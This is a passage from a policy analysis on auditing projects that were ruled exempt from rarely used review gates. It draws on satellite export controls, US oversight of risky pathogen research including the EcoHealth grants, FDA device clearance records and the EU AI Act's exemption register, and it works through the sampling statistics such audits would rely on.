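The government's own assessment offers little evidence that the strict controls had reduced the hazard. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that keeping less critical satellites on the munitions list brought limited security benefits, because other countries sold equivalents. As foreign buyers turned away from American parts, the United States also learned less about what they were building. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries, and about six were refused or returned for lack of information, but these figures don't include exporters who never applied.

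The departments still wanted controls. They warned that even ordinary satellites could give a less advanced country its first military communications, and that advice from American engineers could help it more than the hardware. Congress allowed the change in the defence act for fiscal 2013, and in May 2014 a rule in the Federal Register (2014) revised the munitions list. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's controls that November, while military and high-performance imaging satellites stayed on the list.

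This reversal was a poor test of whether the old behaviour comes back when a rule is reversed, because it kept the ban on sending satellites with any American content to China. The customers with the most reason to buy ITAR-free satellites therefore still had that reason. According to Hoffner, the French manufacturer had also given up its ITAR-free line by 2013, before the rule changed.

A State Department investigation found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable of the supposedly ITAR-free satellites, had always contained some American parts, which their US suppliers had exported without the required licences. Someone counting ITAR-free satellites would have recorded it as a redesign to avoid American parts, when it was partly a case of suppliers failing to send parts for licence review.

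The satellite case is evidence of project avoidance, especially by moving work abroad, and it rules out a lack of eligible projects as the explanation. It cannot show how much of the lost market share the rule caused. The case is still useful for studying gates with few projects, because investigators can trace a single satellite's parts and find out what its makers did.

### When only a few projects are eligible

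The counting methods quickly become unreliable as the number of projects falls. Suppose a military averages two projects a year that would need review, and four appear in the year after it loosens the rule. If the projects arise independently and the true average is still two, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year in seven. A comparison group that small would add more random variation.

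Having few rule changes matters less when there are many unaffected categories to compare them with. Rogers judged the 12 moves from Class III to Class II against the ordinary variation among other devices. In the simplest case, a regulator changes the rule for one category and leaves 20 similar ones alone. If the change had no effect, that category would still have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of showing the largest rise.

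The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support could allow a before-and-after study, because it relaxed the rules for some kinds of medical software and not for others. Researchers would have to find the exempt products in hospital purchasing records or sellers' catalogues, since their makers do not have to register them. There are not 20 similar categories of autonomous weapons to compare. The few leading AI companies have loosened parts of their policies at around the same time, so none of them is an unaffected comparison for the others.

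## Audits of projects that were ruled exempt

Auditors can test exemption decisions directly by reassessing projects that were ruled exempt, which requires no rule change or comparison group. If many of the decisions were wrong, reclassification or missed referrals explain at least some of the missing reviews. If almost none were wrong, the cause is probably something else, such as restraint, a narrow rule or a lack of eligible projects.

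### Judging 200 exemptions again

The auditors list every project exempted over a given period and draw a random sample themselves, instead of letting the agency or company pick the files. Experts then judge each project without knowing the original ruling. The auditors mix in some projects that did go to review, both to keep the experts from assuming that every project was exempted and to test their judgment. If the experts would have exempted a third of the projects that needed review, they have probably missed at least a third of the wrong exemptions too.

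Suppose there are 2,000 exempted projects, and the experts find that 6 in a sample of 200 should have had a review. That rate of 3% implies about 60 wrong exemptions in all, with a 95% confidence range of 1.1% to 6.4%, or roughly 22 to 128 projects. Even 22 would be a serious finding for a gate that has never held a review. If the auditors sampled 800 projects and again found 3%, the range would narrow to roughly 40 to 90 projects.

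The experts' own mistakes can matter more than the size of the sample. If they wrongly reject 2% of sound exemptions, about four of the six findings are false alarms, and the true total is nearer 20 than 60. An error rate of 2% would be very good where the trigger for review is a vague word. Two experts should therefore judge each project separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

An audit of exemptions doesn't cover projects that nobody ever classified. Auditors can roughly estimate how many there are by comparing the list of classified projects with an independent source. If they find 100 relevant experiments in scientific journals and only 80 are on the list, the list is probably about 80% complete, so a list of 2,000 projects would be missing about 500. But this assumes that unpublished projects are as likely to be listed as published ones, which is doubtful if somebody wanted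 to keep them quiet.

### Four referrals in eight years

US oversight of research on dangerous pathogens is the most complete public example of officials exempting projects from a rarely used review gate. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, identified 21 affected projects. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services set up a review gate, the P3CO framework, so that funding could resume.

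The framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are produced by making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, and are likely to spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use one. A group of departmental reviewers then weighed the risks and benefits and made a non-binding recommendation. The group could not review a project that no agency had referred.

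The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the gate five years later. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), agencies had referred three proposals by September 2022, all from the NIH institute for infectious diseases (NIAID). Two were bird flu projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted, and NIH let them continue after review. The third, also on influenza, went ahead after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen, an act of restraint that the review seems to have brought about. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that agencies had referred a fourth project by July 2025 and that one of the four never received funding.

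A denominator for these four is hard to find. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the pathogens and toxins covered by a related policy on research that others could misuse. Many of these could never have needed the review, because the policy's list includes hazards such as anthrax that do not spread easily between people. The list also omits the bat coronaviruses that later caused the most controversy. The 21 paused projects are a better denominator, though the pause applied to a wider range of experiments than the framework.

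### What "reasonably anticipated" left out

The department never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean a dangerous pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. A proposal with a 30% chance of producing a pandemic virus would not need review under either reading.

Officials disagreed about whether the criteria were clear enough. Those at the department and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepted that the wording was subjective and that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined and adequate. But NIAID had written its own guidance on when to refer a project, telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion", and GAO took the guidance as a sign that the criteria were not clear enough.

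The framework also excluded naturally occurring pathogens, however dangerous, because it did not count them as enhanced. It exempted surveillance, such as collecting viruses and sequencing their genes, and the development and production of vaccines, including making strains that multiply quickly. These exclusions had a good purpose, since a long review could delay a vaccine in an epidemic. But the vaccine exclusion depended on why researchers altered a virus, which does not determine how dangerous the altered virus is.

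Federal biosecurity advisers also worried that the definition was too narrow. In a draft report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, they warned that focusing on pathogens that are both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could miss some research. They wanted the rule to cover moderately transmissible pathogens too.

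Some projects were changed before anyone referred them. When NIAID's internal committee found that a proposal needed departmental review, the researchers could accept the review, remove or modify the risky part, or submit a new proposal. A count of referrals leaves out projects that were modified or replaced. The committee's files would show how many there were and whether the changes made them safer.

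### Three grants to EcoHealth Alliance

The department's inspector general audited three NIH awards, totaling about $8 million, to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies diseases spreading from wildlife. EcoHealth had passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that NIH had referred none of the three for departmental review. The records behind those decisions varied widely.

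| Award | What the records show | What an auditor could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bat coronaviruses (2014) | Letters between NIAID and EcoHealth in 2016, and a second ruling in 2018 | The reasoning and the evidence for it |
| Viruses in Southeast Asia (2020) | Staff questions, EcoHealth's reply and a decision, all within about a week | The reasoning, though staff never sent the case to NIAID's committee |
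| Nipah virus in Bangladesh (2020) | NIAID's later statement that it had reviewed the application | Only the application itself |

In the bat coronavirus project, researchers combined parts of different viruses to make hybrids. NIAID staff suspected in 2016 that the funding pause applied. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop and report if any grew much faster than expected. NIAID accepted this. In 2018 it ruled that the new framework did not apply either, but required EcoHealth to report immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as the natural virus.

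EcoHealth's report on the year to May 2019 was due that September. NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 and received it in August. NIH then concluded that a hybrid had exceeded the limit, that EcoHealth should have reported this at once, and that the work might have needed departmental review. EcoHealth disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth, and said it had already reported the same experiment a year earlier. The inspector general agreed with NIH that an annual progress report is not immediate notice, but found that NIH had never clearly defined how or when to give it. (NIH told the auditors it does not believe the experiments are connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.)

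NIH officials defended their ruling by citing the framework's wording. They told GAO that the bat viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens, because nobody had shown that they infect people, and that the experiments were not expected to make them more dangerous to humans. This is a plausible reading of the text but less convincing as a safety policy, because scientists were studying these viruses to find out whether they could infect people. A 2013 study had already found that one bat coronavirus could infect human cells. On NIH's reading, work to enhance a new virus might not need review until the virus had infected someone.

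The inspector general did not say whether NIH's rulings were right, calling that a scientific issue "beyond our scope and expertise". GAO examined the standard for referral but did not check whether officials had applied it correctly to a sample of projects. Even in this heavily investigated case, neither audit had independent scientists reassess the exempted projects. The inspector general recommended that NIH check whether NIAID staff were following their own rule to err on the side of inclusion, and NIH broadly agreed with the recommendations. The one recommendation of 15 that the inspector general still lists as open asks NIH to define "immediate" notice.

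### A ban, with random checks

The government issued a broader replacement for the framework in May 2024. A year later, before that policy had been in use for long, President Trump ordered a stricter one and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful). NIH suspended its funding for such research in June 2025.

The United States Government (2026) published the new policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society if the research has, or has a substantial risk of having, any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that only might have such a result needs review by a new independent body, which must make sure the ban does not apply. The policy covers all pathogens, and research counts as risky if experts would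 expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood". This threshold is much clearer than "reasonably anticipated", and the 30% proposal would now need review.

The policy also allows audits of exemptions. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must determine whether the project falls under either category and confirm the answer in writing. Funding agencies must keep these records for auditors. Each year, the review body may check a random sample of up to 25% of the negative answers. A scientist or institution that deliberately gives a false one can lose federal funding for up to five years.

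How much these audits reveal will depend on how many answers the body checks. Suppose scientists give 20,000 negative answers a year. If the body checks 300 at random and finds no errors, there could still be about 200 wrong answers. If it checks the full 25% and finds none, there are unlikely to be more than about ten, but that would take 5,000 scientific reviews. The policy allows these audits but doesn't require them or call for blind judging. The body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, but not on what the audits find.

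*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, says the policy replaces several complex and subjective ones with "a single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules fear that vague wording will add to the confusion. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

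The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Scientists who face a five-year penalty for a false answer may avoid borderline projects, including useful ones. An audit of negative answers would find nothing wrong, because those projects would no longer exist.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees, so the first full year of results will not be available for some time.

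Privately funded research remains a gap. In 2022 White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must now report such work each year, whoever pays for it, which should make the list more complete. Companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

### Written reasons for skipping review

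Medical device makers already keep records that auditors could use. When a company changes a device cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, it must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly alters the intended use. If so, the company needs a new clearance. If not, it keeps a written record of its reasons, often called a letter to file. FDA inspectors can read these records when they visit, but companies do not send them to the agency, so the FDA has no national list from which to draw a random sample.

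In 2010, Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass down the throat to treat the bile ducts, in the United States after deciding that it did not need a new FDA clearance. The FDA later disagreed and asked for a submission. By the time it cleared a modified version in January 2016, investigators had linked the scopes to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections, some fatal. An early audit of the company's decision might have brought the design to the FDA years sooner, but it might not have prevented the infections, because hospitals also had outbreaks with other makers' duodenoscopes.

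The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring a public list of exempted systems. By default, it classifies AI systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and education, as high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt its own system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database with a short summary of its reasons. The authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

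In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the registration duty to reduce paperwork. Providers would still have had to write assessments, but auditors would have lost the list they need to sample them, and an authority can only request an assessment from a company it knows about. The Council and the European Parliament restored the duty in the text they provisionally agreed in May 2026, which also postponed the rules for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Entries for policing and migration go into a part of the database that the public cannot see, so outside researchers will be able to audit hiring software but not police software.

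The Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers but not of exemptions, so its exemption records are more like the device makers' letters than like the EU database.

### Secrecy, cost and hindsight

Secrecy makes audits harder but does not rule them out. Auditors with security clearances could re-examine 50 exempted weapons and publish only the number of wrong rulings. Reviewers' names can also be sensitive. The health department told GAO that it kept the identities of its pathogen review group's members confidential partly because staff had received threats. GAO replied that the department could still describe the members' qualifications, which would let outsiders judge whether the group had the right expertise.

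Expert time is a more practical limit. If two experts each need a day per project, a sample of 200 takes 400 working days, not counting the time to settle disagreements. Auditors can save time by checking a larger share of borderline projects, where wrong exemptions are most likely, and a smaller share of the rest, as long as they weight the results accordingly.

Auditors who are both independent and expert are also hard to find. The inspector general was independent of NIH but could not judge the virology. NIH had virologists who could, but it would have been reviewing its own rulings. A company that invites its own auditor, as Anthropic did with METR, may get an expert who is willing to criticise it, but the company still decides whether the audit happens and what the auditor sees. One remedy is for a regulator to choose the auditors and the sample, and to charge the company for the audit.

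Auditors must also avoid judging old decisions by later results. A hybrid virus grew faster than expected in 2019, but that does not prove NIAID was wrong in 2016 to expect otherwise. When judging a ruling, the experts should see only what the original officials could have known. They should record separately whether the project turned out to be hazardous. If most rulings were reasonable at the time but many projects still became dangerous, the agency needs to check on projects after they start, and better classification training would not help much. In the EcoHealth case, NIAID imposed such a check but failed to notice for nearly two years that the required report was missing.

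### When somebody speaks up

People who work on a project can report it even if it isn't on any list. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told federal regulators about a planned experiment that could have enhanced the virus that causes COVID-19. The virus was not on the government's list of controlled pathogens. CDC officials told GAO that listing it would have slowed testing and treatment during the pandemic. That November, after the tip, the CDC added hybrids of the virus and the original SARS virus to the list, warning that an escape could cause another public health emergency.

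The report came from an official, not a whistleblower acting against an employer, and it concerned a gap in the rules rather than a mistaken exemption. An audit of exemptions would probably have missed the gap, because nobody had needed to rule on the experiment. But the new rule covered little more than the case that prompted it. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported making a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. This needed no approval under the list because the hybrid contained nothing from the original SARS virus.

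Reports from staff cannot show how common a problem is, because they depend on who notices it and who dares to speak. A lack of reports may mean that staff have nothing to report or that they fear for their jobs. California's SB 53 is meant to reduce that fear at large AI developers. It protects employees who assess catastrophic risks from retaliation and requires the companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If auditors found several projects wrongly ruled exempt at a company where nobody had used the channel, they would have good reason to ask staff why they hadn't used it.
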